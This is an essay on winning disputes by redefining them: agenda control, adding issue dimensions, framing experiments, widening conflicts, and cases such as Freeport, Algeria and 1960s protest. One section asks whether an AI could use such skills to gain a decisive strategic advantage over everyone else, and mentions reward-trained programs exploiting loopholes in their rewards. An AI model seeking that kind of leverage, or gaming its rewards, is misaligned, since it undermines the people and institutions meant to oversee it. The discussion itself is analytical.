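# Lawfare, legitimacy and political reframing: winning by redefining the contest, and whether AI would be good at it

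## What it means to redefine a contest

To redefine a contest is to change the terms of a dispute instead of competing better under them. The tactic is used in politics, law, war and business. It appeals most to the side that expects to lose, because a party with fewer votes, less money or fewer soldiers may still win if people start arguing about a different question, outsiders join in, or a judge takes over the matter.

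Five elements are enough to describe most contests: the parties, the question at issue between them, a decider, rules and a standard of victory. The decider is the person, body or public whose choice settles the matter. The rules govern what the parties may do and what the decider may take into account, and the standard of victory determines what counts as winning. Unlike in chess, where all five stay fixed throughout the game, any of them can change in politics.

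In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider (1957) argued that political opponents rarely agree on what the issue is, because power goes to whoever defines it. In a college debate, by contrast, both teams accept the motion before anyone speaks. He also denied that rules are neutral. Football rules permit some kinds of violence and penalise others, and he thought political institutions similarly give some conflicts an arena and others none. If he was right, a side that keeps losing may be losing partly because of how the issue is defined or which conflicts the rules favour.

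*The Right Game*, a business strategy article by Nalebuff and Adam Brandenburger (1995), has a similar list. It divides a business game into players, added values, rules, tactics and scope, and advises companies to change one or more of these. One of its examples is Nintendo, which changed the video game business by taking control of the software. Sega then had to change the business again to succeed. The list doesn't include a decider, probably because in a market thousands of customers each decide for themselves. Political and legal disputes usually end when a particular body rules on them, so a party can gain a great deal by moving the dispute to a different body.

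### A village and a quarry

Suppose a company holds a county permit to open a quarry beside a village of four hundred people. The villagers park tractors across the access road. The parties are the villagers and the company, and the question is who controls the road. The police decide it under the ordinary law on obstruction, and the village wins only if the company's trucks never get through. After two days the police tow the tractors away.

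The villagers then shift the argument from the road to their wells. The quarry would cut below the water table, and they ask whether the village's drinking water will stay safe. This new question may well matter to people who thought the tractors a nuisance. When the villagers take the story to the national press, they also change the parties to the dispute. It used to involve one village and one company, and now it also involves readers, a water charity and a couple of members of parliament.

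Next the villagers sue over the permit, arguing that the county never ordered the groundwater study its own regulations require. A judge now decides the dispute, and the ability to hold a road has no bearing on the ruling. The judge will first ask whether the villagers have standing, the recognised right to bring the claim.

Meanwhile somebody finds a pledge in the company's annual report never to endanger a local water supply, and the villagers quote it at every opportunity. This changes the rules, because journalists and shareholders can now judge the company by a pledge that it wrote itself and cannot easily disown, even though no statute obliges the company to honour it. Finally the villagers change the standard of victory by announcing that they will count a two-year delay as a win. A delay may end the project if the company's loan runs out in eighteen months, but if the company can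 outlast the delay, the announcement is mostly consolation.

In practice, one move can change several parts of a contest at once. The lawsuit changes the rules as well as the decider, because a court has its own law of evidence. The question about water also changes the parties, because it gives towns downstream a reason to join in. The company can recast the dispute too, by talking about the sixty jobs the quarry would bring, suing the tractor owners for its losses, or offering to pipe in clean water and calling the matter closed.

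Brandenburger and Stuart, in *Biform Games*, put the business version of this idea into a formal model with two parts. In one part the players make strategic moves that shape the competitive environment. The other part models the environment that results, as a cooperative game. A much cruder calculation than theirs is enough for the village. Let *p* be its chance of winning on the existing terms, *q* the chance that an attempt to recast the dispute takes hold, and *r* the chance of winning the new contest. If a failed attempt leaves the village where it was, its overall chance becomes

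*qr* + (1 − *q*)*p*.

Say the blockade has a 5% chance of success, the judge is 40% likely to hear the case, and the village is 50% likely to win if the judge does. The village's overall chance is then (0.4 × 0.5) + (0.6 × 0.05), or 23%. A side that is nearly certain to lose should therefore try almost any recasting that takes few resources and improves its odds. The 23% somewhat overstates the village's prospects, since a failed lawsuit can leave it with legal bills and less public sympathy than before. The company, with a 95% chance of winning on the current terms, would much rather keep them.

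The sum also separates two hurdles that are easy to confuse. A brilliant argument about groundwater raises *r*, but it doesn't raise *q* if the judge finds that the villagers have no standing.

### Persuasion, rearrangement and coercion

People who write about political tactics often mix up persuading an audience, rearranging its choices and coercing it. Suppose the quarry goes back to a county board of nine members. Five care more about jobs than about peace and quiet, so if the debate is about noise, the quarry wins five to four. But two of those five, and the four opponents, care more about safe water than about jobs. If the board votes on whether to risk the wells for the jobs, the quarry loses six to three.

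The villagers have rearranged the choice so that the board members' unchanged preferences give a new result. To win by persuasion in the strict sense, they would have had to convince at least one of the five to care less about jobs or more about quiet. They could have used coercion instead, for example by blockading the members' houses until the vote went their way.

William Riker, a political scientist, coined the word heresthetic for this kind of rearrangement. Tulis (1991), in *Comment*, quotes him as saying that rhetoric is persuasion, whereas in heresthetic "conviction is at best secondary or not involved at all". Drew, Endo and Noguchi, in *The Heresthetic of Local Government Amalgamation*, add that the practitioner takes preferences as fixed and looks for a way to present the issue that brings the useful ones to mind. They study council mergers in Australia. A politician who wants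 a merger can promise efficiency, which opponents can check against the figures, or talk about the benefits of scale, such as better regional planning and leadership, which hardly anyone can measure.

Rearrangement works in more than one way. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, discusses a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow in which a man called Smith wants a psychiatric clinic to admit him, but the admitting officer refuses. Smith climbs a water tower, lets the police talk him down, and returns to the clinic with them, where they recommend a night's observation. He influences the police by giving them a false belief and the admitting officer by leaving that officer no workable alternative. Noggle also points out that some rearrangements need no change in anyone's decision. A party that redraws electoral districts in its own favour (gerrymandering) can win more seats while every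 voter votes as before.

The county board vote resembles the clinic, since two members decide differently because they face a different choice. The lawsuit is closer to the gerrymander because it overturns the permit even if the board and the company still want what they wanted before.

Noggle discusses these tactics under the heading of manipulation, a word that usually implies blame. Philosophers disagree about what it covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) distinguishes manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion, then identifies problems with several rival definitions. Recasting does not have to be manipulative under any of these definitions, and a lawsuit over a missing groundwater study, for example, may be an honest way to change who decides.

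The line between persuasion and rearrangement is also less clear than the vote count suggests. Framing, which means presenting an issue so that some considerations weigh more than others in the audience's judgement, falls roughly between the two. The encyclopedia's example is a surgeon who can describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. The facts are the same, but some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more often when they hear the first description. It is hard to say whether those patients have changed their preferences or only attended to different ones. The villagers still need ordinary persuasion about a matter of fact, because they must convince people that the quarry threatens the wells. So recasting rarely removes the need to persuade, but it may reduce it, since getting people to believe something new about an aquifer is probably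 easier than getting them to want different things.

Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what a person does. Force acts on the body, as when police carry a protester off the road. A threat makes complying the way to avoid harm. Some philosophers hold that only wrongful threats coerce. According to Kiener, others think that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces just as a robber does. On the second view, the village still relies on coercion when it goes to court. It replaces its own weak force with the stronger force of the state, which will enforce an order to stop work if the company ignores it.

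Most companies, though, would obey the order long before anyone had to enforce it. In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, Hurd gives three reasons why an actor might obey a rule: it fears punishment, it thinks obeying is in its own interest, or it believes the rule is legitimate. Legitimacy is the belief that an actor, rule or institution is rightful and ought to be obeyed or supported. Because it is a belief, one party may grant it to a court while another does not. Hurd also argues that control by coercion alone requires constant surveillance and breeds resentment. A decider whom both sides regard as legitimate can settle a dispute with much less of both.

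When a party to an armed conflict turns to law in this way, it is usually called lawfare. *Lawfare* (Dunlap, 2009) defines the term as the strategy of using or misusing law as a substitute for traditional military means. Dunlap, a US Air Force lawyer, introduced the modern sense of the term in 2001 and holds that either side in a war can use the law as a weapon. People now also use the word for attempts to defeat an opponent through law in any kind of conflict.

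### Why the question arises for AI

AI programs have beaten the best humans at one game after another, and in each the designers had settled all five elements in advance. A recent example is Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players have incomplete information. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that learned by playing against itself, rewarded only for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it came first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month run on the public ladder, and it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. The simulator produces over 40 million frames of play a second on a single processor, so practice took very little computing time.

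When rules are this exact, researchers can sometimes measure how far superhuman play falls short of perfect play. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compares a program's moves with those of an exact solver in Connect Four and the small board game Chomp. A program can win most of its games and still miss the best move in some positions. Nobody could build such a solver for the quarry dispute, because the villagers' best moves were not on any list of legal moves and no simulator can replay a county board's decisions a million times.

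Game-playing programs can still be inventive. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects anecdotes about programs that learn from rewards, and argues from them that such programs discover new knowledge, including ideas that changed how experts approach Go. The same inventiveness can produce solutions that satisfy the letter of a reward but violate its spirit. Finding such loopholes is at least related to recasting a contest. But a loophole in a program's reward works whether or not anybody approves, while most recastings hold only if other people go along with them, such as an editor who runs the story or a judge who takes the case.

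Practice against copies of oneself may be poor preparation for that. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that self-play without human language or human partners is an unpromising way to learn to communicate with people. Its example is the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The optimal reply is to accept any positive offer, but people often refuse low ones out of fairness or pride. A program that had only played itself might offer a penny, be refused, and get nothing. The villagers' campaign depends on reactions like these at almost every stage.

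On the other hand, there is reason to take seriously the possibility that AI would be good at this. The campaign consists largely of words, such as a press story, a legal brief, an awkward quotation or an announcement about what counts as winning. Language models can draft all of these, and they learn from an enormous body of human writing that the Generals.io program never saw.

The first question is how far skill at redefining contests depends on command of language and the ability to model other people. The second is whether an AI much better than any human at both would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one actor to get its way against all the others combined. The answers depend partly on what AI models can do and partly on how such contests have gone among humans. In the human cases, it matters how often the weaker side's skill decided the outcome,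 and how often the outcome depended on something no argument could have changed, such as who had standing to sue or when the loan ran out.

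## Changing the question people are divided over

Riker thought that a losing politician could often recover by getting people to divide over something else. In *The art of political manipulation* (1986), he tells twelve stories about heresthetic. In one, Abraham Lincoln outmanoeuvres Stephen Douglas, and in another a parliamentary trick defeats the Equal Rights Amendment in the Virginia Senate in 1980. Riker grouped the techniques into agenda control, strategic voting and adding a dimension. Agenda control means deciding which options people vote on and in what order. Strategic voting means voting against a real preference at one stage to get a better result at the end. Adding a dimension means raising a second issue that divides people along a different line from the first. The review *Rational Choice and British Politics* (2002) discusses how Iain McLean applied the idea to British history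 from Peel to Blair.

### Adding options to the list

The first two techniques are easiest to see in a small vote. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, imagines a university reception where the caterer will serve only one drink. Five guests from the business school rank beer first and coffee second. Four teetotal theologians rank coffee first and beer last. The university uses the Borda count, which gives a drink no points for coming last on a guest's list, one point for second to last, and so on. With six drinks to rank, coffee beats beer by 40 points to 25.

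The organiser wants alcohol, so adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka. The business school ranks all four between beer and coffee, while the theologians rank them last, below beer. Beer now beats coffee by 61 to 56. Nobody has changed their mind about beer or coffee, and none of the new drinks comes close to winning.

If the theologians realise what the organiser is doing, they can vote strategically by pretending to like beer less than vodka. Beer then drops to 45 points and coffee wins with 56. So the organiser has to know the guests' tastes fairly well, and the plan depends on the theologians not noticing it.

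### Adding a second issue

Suppose three equal blocs on a council, A, B and C, are deciding how large a quarry to allow. A wants 2 hectares, B wants 5 and C wants 8, and each bloc votes for whichever proposal is nearest to what it wants. Any two blocs make a majority. B gets its way, because B and C will vote down anything smaller than 5 hectares, and A and B will vote down anything larger.

Then someone in bloc A asks how much the quarry company should pay into a fund to protect the local wells. A and C both want $8 million, and B wants $2 million. Each bloc's ideal is now a pair of numbers: (2, 8) for A, (5, 2) for B and (8, 8) for C. If every bloc cares as much about one hectare as about $1 million, the straight-line distance from a bloc's ideal to a proposal measures how much the bloc dislikes that proposal. The distance from A's ideal to (5, 2), for example, is √(3² + 6²), or about 6.71.

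| Proposal (hectares, $ million) | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | 6.71 | 0 | 6.71 |
| (5, 5) | 4.24 | 3.00 | 4.24 |
| (4.2, 4.6) | 4.05 | 2.72 | 5.10 |
| (6, 3.9) | 5.73 | 2.15 | 4.56 |
| (6, 12) | 5.66 | 10.05 | 4.47 |

B's ideal, (5, 2), now loses to (5, 5). A and C still disagree just as much about the size of the quarry, but they both want a bigger fund, so they vote together. But (5, 5) can be beaten too, because A and B prefer (4.2, 4.6). B and C prefer (6, 3.9) to (4.2, 4.6), and A and C prefer (5, 5) to (6, 3.9). After these three votes the council is back at (5, 5), and it could repeat the cycle.

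Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that this kind of cycle is normal when majority votes cover two or more issues, and that it can include every possible policy. The exception is when some policy is in the middle from every direction, which requires an unlikely degree of symmetry. Otherwise, whoever controls the agenda can use a series of majority votes to move from any policy to any other, even one that everybody likes less. In the example, the agenda setter can move the council from (5, 5) to (4.2, 4.6) and then to (6, 3.9). A and C will then vote for (6, 12), because it is slightly nearer to both of them than (6, 3.9). Each vote passes two to one, but all three blocs prefer (5, 5) to the final policy.

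The theorem assumes that the agenda setter knows what everyone wants, can propose anything, and can end the voting at the right moment. If anyone could propose (5, 5) again after (6, 12) had passed, it would win unanimously. The theorem also assumes that voters always back the nearer proposal without looking ahead. Suppose A slightly prefers (4.2, 4.6) in the first round but looks ahead and votes for (5, 5). Then (5, 5) beats both later proposals, and A ends up 4.24 from its ideal point instead of 5.66.

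According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, earlier theory predicted that an agenda setter would have near-dictatorial influence over sincere voters and considerably less over strategic ones. But that theory covered only one type of agenda, and Congress often uses others. When the analysis includes every type that common parliamentary practice allows, the agenda matters more, even if everyone votes strategically.

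Rules can protect a majority too. As Dowding notes, Riker's student Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1979 that institutions produce stability where majority rule alone would not. If the council must vote on the quarry and the fund separately, the middle position wins each vote and the result is (5, 8). In a direct vote, (4, 7.5) would beat (5, 8), but under this rule nobody can propose changing both at once. Dowding also quotes the theorists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks, who point out that results like McKelvey's are facts about voting rules and not about how people behave. So whether politicians actually win by changing the question has to be settled by historical evidence.

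### Lincoln's question at Freeport

In 1858 Lincoln was trying to take Douglas's seat in the US Senate. Douglas, a Democrat, held that the settlers in each western territory should decide whether to allow slavery. This doctrine had kept Northern and Southern Democrats together, but a year earlier the Supreme Court had ruled in the Dred Scott case that Congress could not keep slavery out of the territories. In their debate at Freeport, Illinois, Lincoln asked whether the people of a territory could lawfully exclude slavery before they formed a state constitution. If Douglas said no, he would abandon his own doctrine in front of the Illinois voters, but if he said yes, he would offend the Southern Democrats, whose support he needed to become president.

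Douglas said yes. He argued that slavery could not last a day anywhere without local police regulations, so a hostile territorial legislature could keep it out whatever the court decided. He kept his Senate seat. Two years later the Democrats split and ran two candidates, Douglas and John Breckinridge, and Lincoln won the presidency with 40% of the popular vote. Riker saw the question as a trap because either answer would cost Douglas part of his coalition.

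The evidence that Lincoln planned all this is thin. *Freeport, August 27, 1858*, a page about the debate from the history website Mr. Lincoln and Freedom, quotes the well-known story that Lincoln's friends warned him the question would return Douglas to the Senate, and that he told them he was "after larger game". William Herndon, Lincoln's law partner, passed the story on but doubted the wording, because Lincoln was so secretive. The historian Benjamin Thomas doubted that Lincoln was looking ahead to 1860, and thought he more likely wanted to widen the existing breach between Douglas and the Democrats loyal to President Buchanan.

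The question Lincoln asked at Freeport was also not new. The historian Don Fehrenbacher found that Lincoln had already put it to Douglas in July, and concluded that Lincoln exploited Douglas's difficulties but did not create them. Senator Lyman Trumbull had asked the same question in June 1856. In 1856 Douglas could reply that it was a matter for the courts and that a good Democrat would accept their decision. By 1858 the Supreme Court had ruled, so that answer no longer helped him, and the ruling caused much of the difficulty he faced at Freeport.

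### Mackie against Riker

For Riker, Freeport was one episode in a forty-year campaign. In the political scientist Gerry Mackie's summary, *Unmanipulating the manipulation*, Riker held that leading Democrats suppressed the slavery issue with the Missouri Compromise of 1820 so that parties would divide over economics instead, with the Democrats broadly representing farmers and the Whigs commerce. The northern Whigs usually lost on that division, so they looked for an issue that would split the Democrats. Their first attempt was the Wilmot Proviso of 1846, a proposal to ban slavery in land taken from Mexico, and the effort succeeded with Lincoln's election. Riker also estimated how voters in 1860 would have ranked all four presidential candidates. By his figures, the top three formed a cycle, and a different voting rule could have produced a different president.

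That chapter is part of a long attack on Riker's school. In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie (2003) argues that cycles, agenda control, strategic voting and the manipulation of issues are not harmful, frequent or incurable enough to discredit democracy. The book examines every serious historical example, only a dozen or so from almost three thousand years of politics. Mackie argues that in each one the manipulation either didn't happen or is supported by very weak evidence. Mackie accepts that politicians attempt manipulation, but thinks other professional politicians are too canny to fall for it.

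In *Antebellum politics concluded*, Mackie recalculated the 1860 election under five other voting rules, including head-to-head comparison and the Borda count, and Douglas wins under all of them. The head-to-head ranking is Douglas, Lincoln, Bell, Breckinridge, so there is no cycle at the top. On this account, Lincoln won because the actual system counted only first choices and the electoral college turned his 40% into a majority. Riker's examples proved only that voting rules can disagree, and Mackie had given a more general reason to expect agreement in an earlier paper. *Is Democracy Impossible?* points out that people's rankings are at least mildly correlated with one another, and that reasonable voting rules then tend to choose the same winner.

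Reviewers were divided. Hinich (2005), in a review also titled *Democracy Defended*, found Mackie's reading of the theorists "excessively argumentative". Dowding thought the historical chapters were the best part of the book and left the history largely unchallenged, but he defended Riker's theory. The drinks example comes from that defence. The Borda count, which Mackie favours, gave different winners depending on how many unwanted drinks were on the list, so it's hard to see its result as the true will of the guests.

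Mackie seems to have the better case on the history, although nobody polled voters in 1860 and both sets of rankings are partly guesswork. But a party that wants to win by changing the question needs its opponents to split, whether or not there is a cycle. Under the rules of 1860, a split among Lincoln's opponents helped him a great deal even if most voters preferred Douglas. Slavery had divided the Democrats long before Freeport, so the history doesn't support the idea that a clever question caused the split. Lincoln probably made the division harder to hide.

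### Testing new questions on real people

Riker's theory takes preferences as fixed, but framing can change the answers people give to the same question. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault asked people in a survey whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally. 85% said yes when the question began by mentioning the importance of free speech, compared with 45% when it began with the risk of violence. But respondents who heard both considerations mostly chose the side that fitted their own values.

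Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied this kind of competition in 2007 in two experiments with adults and students, one about a plan to limit urban growth and the other about a rally by an extremist group. They first asked other people to rate possible arguments, to identify strong and weak frames. For the growth plan, preserving open space was a strong argument in favour and economic cost a strong argument against. Participants read one frame, the same frame twice, or a mixture from both sides, and then gave their opinion on a seven-point scale. A control group read no frame.

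A strong frame with no opposition moved opinion, while a weak one did little. Repeating a frame also added little. When strong frames from both sides met, they largely cancelled out, leaving average opinion close to that of the control group. A strong frame beat a weak one even if people saw the weak one twice, and the weak frame sometimes pushed people further towards the other side. These results are discouraging for a party that plans to repeat its message until people accept it, but more encouraging for a small party with a good argument, if it can get the argument in front of the audience.

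A frame's effect also depends on who uses it. In an earlier experiment, Druckman attributed the same frame either to Colin Powell, the former general, or to Jerry Springer, the host of a rowdy talk show. The frame affected opinion only when attributed to Powell.

Moral reframing is a more deliberate technique: a speaker defends a policy using the audience's moral values instead of their own. In 2013, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that an environmental message about purity and contamination, which tends to matter more to conservatives, largely closed the gap between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes. In six further studies, published in 2015, they found that conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that gay couples were proud and patriotic Americans, and that liberals supported military spending more after reading that the armed forces help poor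 people escape disadvantage.

People rarely think of doing this. Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, with a cash prize for the best one. Only 9% appealed to conservative values, while 69% appealed to liberal ones. When conservatives had to persuade liberals that English should be the official language, 8% appealed to liberal values and 59% to conservative ones. So a person or an AI that is better at working out what an opponent cares about may have an advantage.

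Later studies mostly found the same effect on new topics. Jan Voelkel and Feinberg tested criticisms of the two presidential candidates of 2016. Conservatives who read that Donald Trump had been disloyal supported him less than conservatives who read that he had been unfair. Among liberals reading about Hillary Clinton, the accusation of unfairness reduced support more. In two later experiments by Voelkel and Willer, with 4,138 people in total, a candidate with progressive economic policies won more support by talking about family and patriotism than by talking about equality, mainly among conservatives and moderates.

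These results call for caution because most participants read a single message, heard no reply, and gave their opinion straight afterwards. In real campaigns, persuasion usually has small effects. Rabia Kodapanakkal and colleagues found in 2022 that moral frames persuade people but lead them to see the issue as more of a moral matter, which could make a later compromise harder. Non-moral frames also persuaded people, but led them to see the issue as less of a moral matter.

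### When a new question sticks

A new question has the best chance when it brings out a division or a value that is already there. Bloc A could use the water fund because bloc C already wanted a large one, and the purity message could appeal to conservatives because they already cared about contamination. It also helps if the opponent can't easily avoid the question. Douglas could in 1856, but no longer could in 1858. Finally, someone has to be in a position to ask the question. Bloc A was, because it had seats on the council, but a group without seats may first have to interest a wider audience.

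A good question can lose its effect over time. In later work, Chong and Druckman separated competing messages by days or weeks and found that most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had thought carefully about the first message held on to it better. A weaker party therefore has a better chance if it raises its question shortly before the decision, or with an audience that will keep thinking about it.

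A rival who sees the new question coming has several defences. It can answer with an equally strong frame, though a weak one won't work. It can ask for separate votes, or vote strategically. Often the most thorough defence is to concede the new issue. Suppose B gives way on the fund and proposes (5, 8) itself. That point lies halfway between A's ideal and C's, so any change that one of them prefers is worse for the other, and nothing can replace (5, 8) without B's votes. B keeps its 5 hectares but accepts a fund $6 million larger than it wanted.

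The quarry company's offer to pipe in clean water would work the same way. If the villagers' new allies cared only about the water and believe the company will deliver it, they no longer have a reason to oppose the quarry, and the four hundred villagers are left alone with their original complaint.

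## Bringing a wider audience into the dispute

In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), Schattschneider argued that the losing side in a dispute has reason to enlarge it, while the winning side wants to keep it private. He used "scope of conflict" to mean how many people, and which people, are drawn in. The crowd around a street fight is much stronger than either fighter, so the losing fighter would do well to shout something that brings the crowd in on their side.

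Schattschneider had put the point more simply three years earlier: once Harry joins a fight between Tom and Dick, it is a different fight, whatever Harry does. If nobody else can join, everyone knows the balance of forces in advance and the stronger side can count on winning. Appeals to privacy, local control and free enterprise help keep other people out, while appeals to equality and justice help bring them in. Schattschneider also thought people who want to keep conflicts private have a motive to weaken government, because a government with little power can't help the losers who turn to it.

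A small sum shows what a bigger audience does. Say the county puts the quarry to a vote, and at first only people with a direct stake take part: 400 villagers against it and 600 people who want the jobs. Then *n* more people turn out, and a share *s* of them side with the villagers. The villagers win if

400 + *sn* > 600 + (1 − *s*)*n*, which simplifies to *s* > ½ + 100/*n*.

The villagers need the support of more than 60% of the newcomers if 1,000 join, but only a little over 51% if 10,000 do. As the audience grows, the company's original lead matters less and the newcomers' sympathies matter more, so widening the dispute is risky when the villagers don't know which side the bystanders will take.

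### From an event to leverage

Bystanders seldom join a dispute unprompted. They have to see something happen, interpret it in a way that favours the weaker side, have a reason to act, and have some leverage over the stronger side that the weaker side lacks. If any of these four conditions isn't met, the attempt to involve them fails. If each had an independent 50% chance of being met, the attempt would succeed one time in sixteen.

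Organisers of the American civil rights movement improved those odds by careful planning. Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, a study of Black-led protest between 1960 and 1972, notes that they often held Southern protests in the morning so that film could reach New York by plane in time for the evening news. They chose Selma, Alabama, partly because nearby Montgomery had television stations. They also expected the police chiefs in Selma and Birmingham to lose their tempers. Viewers who saw officers beating people who did not hit back needed little explanation of who was in the wrong. Most Black people in Selma could not vote, but many of those viewers could, and the Congress they elected could overrule Alabama. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act five months after police attacked marchers in Selma.

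The police in Albany, Georgia, were harder to use in this way. Their chief, Laurie Pritchett, had them act with restraint, and in July 1962 some protesters threw bricks and bottles at officers. The *New York Times* reported this on its front page. Martin Luther King called off further protests and declared a day of penance.

Neither side can observe the audience's opinion directly. *Contending in Front of an Audience*, an article on social movements and their opponents, argues that both sides judge it by indirect signs, such as how many supporters each side can mobilise and whether public figures speak up for it. A large march may therefore help both by persuading bystanders and by convincing the opponent that bystanders are already persuaded.

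### The boomerang pattern

Sometimes the only audience with leverage is in another country. *Activists Beyond Borders* (Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, 1998) describes how activists reach it. When a government ignores or represses a domestic group, the group sends information to allies abroad, who press their own governments or an international organisation to put pressure on the first government. Keck and Sikkink called this the boomerang pattern, because the complaint leaves the country and comes back with more force.

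One of their cases is Argentina after the military coup of 1976. Exiles and relatives of people the junta had abducted gave evidence to human rights organisations abroad. The United States cut military aid, and later linked the release of export financing to a visit by the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. By the time the commission came in 1979, disappearances had fallen sharply. The junta had also crushed the guerrilla groups, so foreign pressure was probably not the only reason for the decline.

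Keck and Sikkink thought campaigns worked best when they concerned either the denial of legal equality of opportunity or bodily harm to vulnerable people, with a short, clear causal chain leading to whoever was responsible. Torture fits this description much better than soil erosion does. The activist network also has to be dense and its information reliable. The target has to be vulnerable, either because it needs something outsiders can withhold or because it cares about its reputation and is visibly breaking its promises.

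Those two forms of vulnerability suggest different explanations of why a campaign succeeds. *The path of the boomerang* separates the direct effect of naming and shaming a government from that of the pressure other states and organisations then apply. Activists need publicity if shame alone is enough, but otherwise they need an ally that can withhold something from the government.

Such allies are easier to find at some times than at others. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* links the successes of campaigning organisations in the 1990s, including the treaty banning landmines, to the end of the Cold War, when policymakers no longer had to weigh every decision against the East-West balance. Allies may also have their own aims. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes campaigns that run the other way, in which international organisations that meet an obstacle at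 the international level recruit local activists to help overcome it. A local group recruited this way may gain a powerful ally but lose some control over its demands.

### Algeria

When Algeria's war of independence began in November 1954, the French government insisted that it was a domestic matter, as Schattschneider would have expected of the stronger side. Algeria had been part of France under the constitution since 1848, and about a million of its people were citizens of European descent.

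When the Front de Libération Nationale (FLN) started the war, it immediately announced that it would internationalise the Algerian question. Connelly (2002), in *A Diplomatic Revolution*, found that its future leaders had concluded years earlier that they could not defeat France by force alone, and had planned to use international opinion against Paris. According to Teniou, in *The Algerian Revolution in the United Nations*, the national movement had long seen international legitimacy as the best route to independence because it gave other states grounds to judge French rule.

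The FLN lost the military struggle. The French army won the Battle of Algiers in 1957 and closed the borders in 1958 with electrified wire, minefields and artillery. By 1960 it had reduced the fighters inside Algeria to scattered bands. When formal peace talks opened at Evian in May 1961, fewer than 15,000 of these fighters faced an army of half a million, and they had nothing heavier than mortars and machine guns.

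The FLN did much better abroad. Its representatives held press conferences, circulated human rights reports and went to youth congresses. In 1958 it formed a provisional government. This government controlled no territory, and its ministers were all in exile or in prison, but foreign governments received its envoys with 21-gun salutes. Connelly's earlier article *Rethinking the Cold War and Decolonization* (2001) recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev embraced the provisional government's foreign minister, Belkacem Krim, while visiting the United Nations in autumn 1960. That December the General Assembly voted 63 to 8 to recognise the Algerians' right to self-determination.

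The General Assembly could not make France leave. The United States had real leverage, but at first it tried to avoid both a split with France and criticism from its Arab allies. French attempts to isolate the rebels made that harder. In 1956 the French military seized FLN leaders on a flight to Tunisia, and France joined the attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal, partly because Egypt supported the rebellion. The Suez war worsened the financial deficits that left France open to American pressure. In 1958 French aircraft bombed a Tunisian border village in retaliation for FLN attacks, and Washington used economic pressure to protect Tunisia and push for a settlement. The French National Assembly rejected American mediation and brought down the government. A settler uprising in Algiers followed, and Charles de Gaulle returned to power.

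American pressure contributed to the collapse of the Fourth Republic in 1958, but the war lasted another four years. French leaders still acted as if foreign opinion mattered a great deal. They usually timed their peace proposals for the annual UN debate on Algeria, and de Gaulle, who often denied that foreign opinion influenced him, put much more effort than his predecessors into trying to change it.

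Connelly considers the international struggle the main reason for the French withdrawal, but the book describes others. The Algerians kept fighting for more than seven years and lost as many as 500,000 lives, and by 1960 most of their effective forces were sheltering in Tunisia and Morocco. The war had also become a danger to France itself. In April 1961 a group of officers seized power in Algiers and threatened to land paratroops in Paris. De Gaulle also worried about population growth, and asked how France could absorb ten million Muslims who would soon be twenty million and then forty. French voters supported self-determination for Algeria too, with about 75% approving it in a referendum in January 1961.

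In *The French in Algeria, 1954-1962, Military Success, Failure of Grand Strategy*, a US Army War College paper, Towers (2002) puts more weight on French mistakes, but also argues that international sentiment and an impression of French weakness had revived the independence movement. In *The End of Empire and the Transnational System*, a review of Connelly's book, Clancy-Smith (2012) notes that Connelly presents de Gaulle as less of a visionary than earlier histories do. If de Gaulle did not foresee the end of French Algeria from the start, there was more room for pressure to change his mind.

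Good evidence shows that French officials cared about opinion abroad, but it is harder to tell whether they would have given way to it if Algeria had been easy to hold. The diplomacy and the fighting probably depended on each other. The guerrillas kept Algeria in the news and made it hard for France to stay, while success abroad gave them a reason to keep fighting. The rebels often received less foreign aid than they had hoped for, but the French overestimated it and made decisions accordingly.

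### Protest and votes in the 1960s

Wasow's study comes closer to a test of tactics than the Algerian war does, because it covers hundreds of protests in different places, some peaceful and some violent. Wasow compared the Democratic share of the presidential vote in American counties in 1964, 1968 and 1972. He counted a county as exposed if a protest with at least ten participants (or, in one of the two datasets, ten arrests) had taken place within 100 miles of it in the two years before the election. Comparing each county with itself over time removed the effect of characteristics that didn't change. Many of the comparisons used only counties at least 90% white, where the county total is a fair guide to how white people voted.

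| Comparison | Type of protest | Change in Democratic share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same counties, 1964–72 | Nonviolent | +1.6 to +2.5 |
| Same counties, 1964–72 | Violent | −2.2 to −5.4 |
| Counties near and far from a protest, 1968 | Violent, April 1968 | −1.6 to −1.8 |
| Counties with more and less rain, 1968 | Violent, April 1968 | −5.6 to −7.9 |

The last row uses rainfall because riots do not happen at random, and a county near a riot may differ from others in ways that also affect its vote. A white gunman murdered King on April 4, 1968, and 137 violent protests followed, about 95% of them within a week. Rain tends to keep people indoors. If rain that week affected the November vote only by preventing riots, comparing wetter and drier counties is almost as good as an experiment. As a check, Wasow looked at rain in early April, before the murder, and in the last three weeks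 of the month, and found no significant relation to the vote.

Wasow then simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without those riots. Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat, beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the runs. The simulation assumed that the riots had lowered Humphrey's vote share by close to 1.96 points in each exposed county, so the 75% leaves out most of the uncertainty about how large the effect was.

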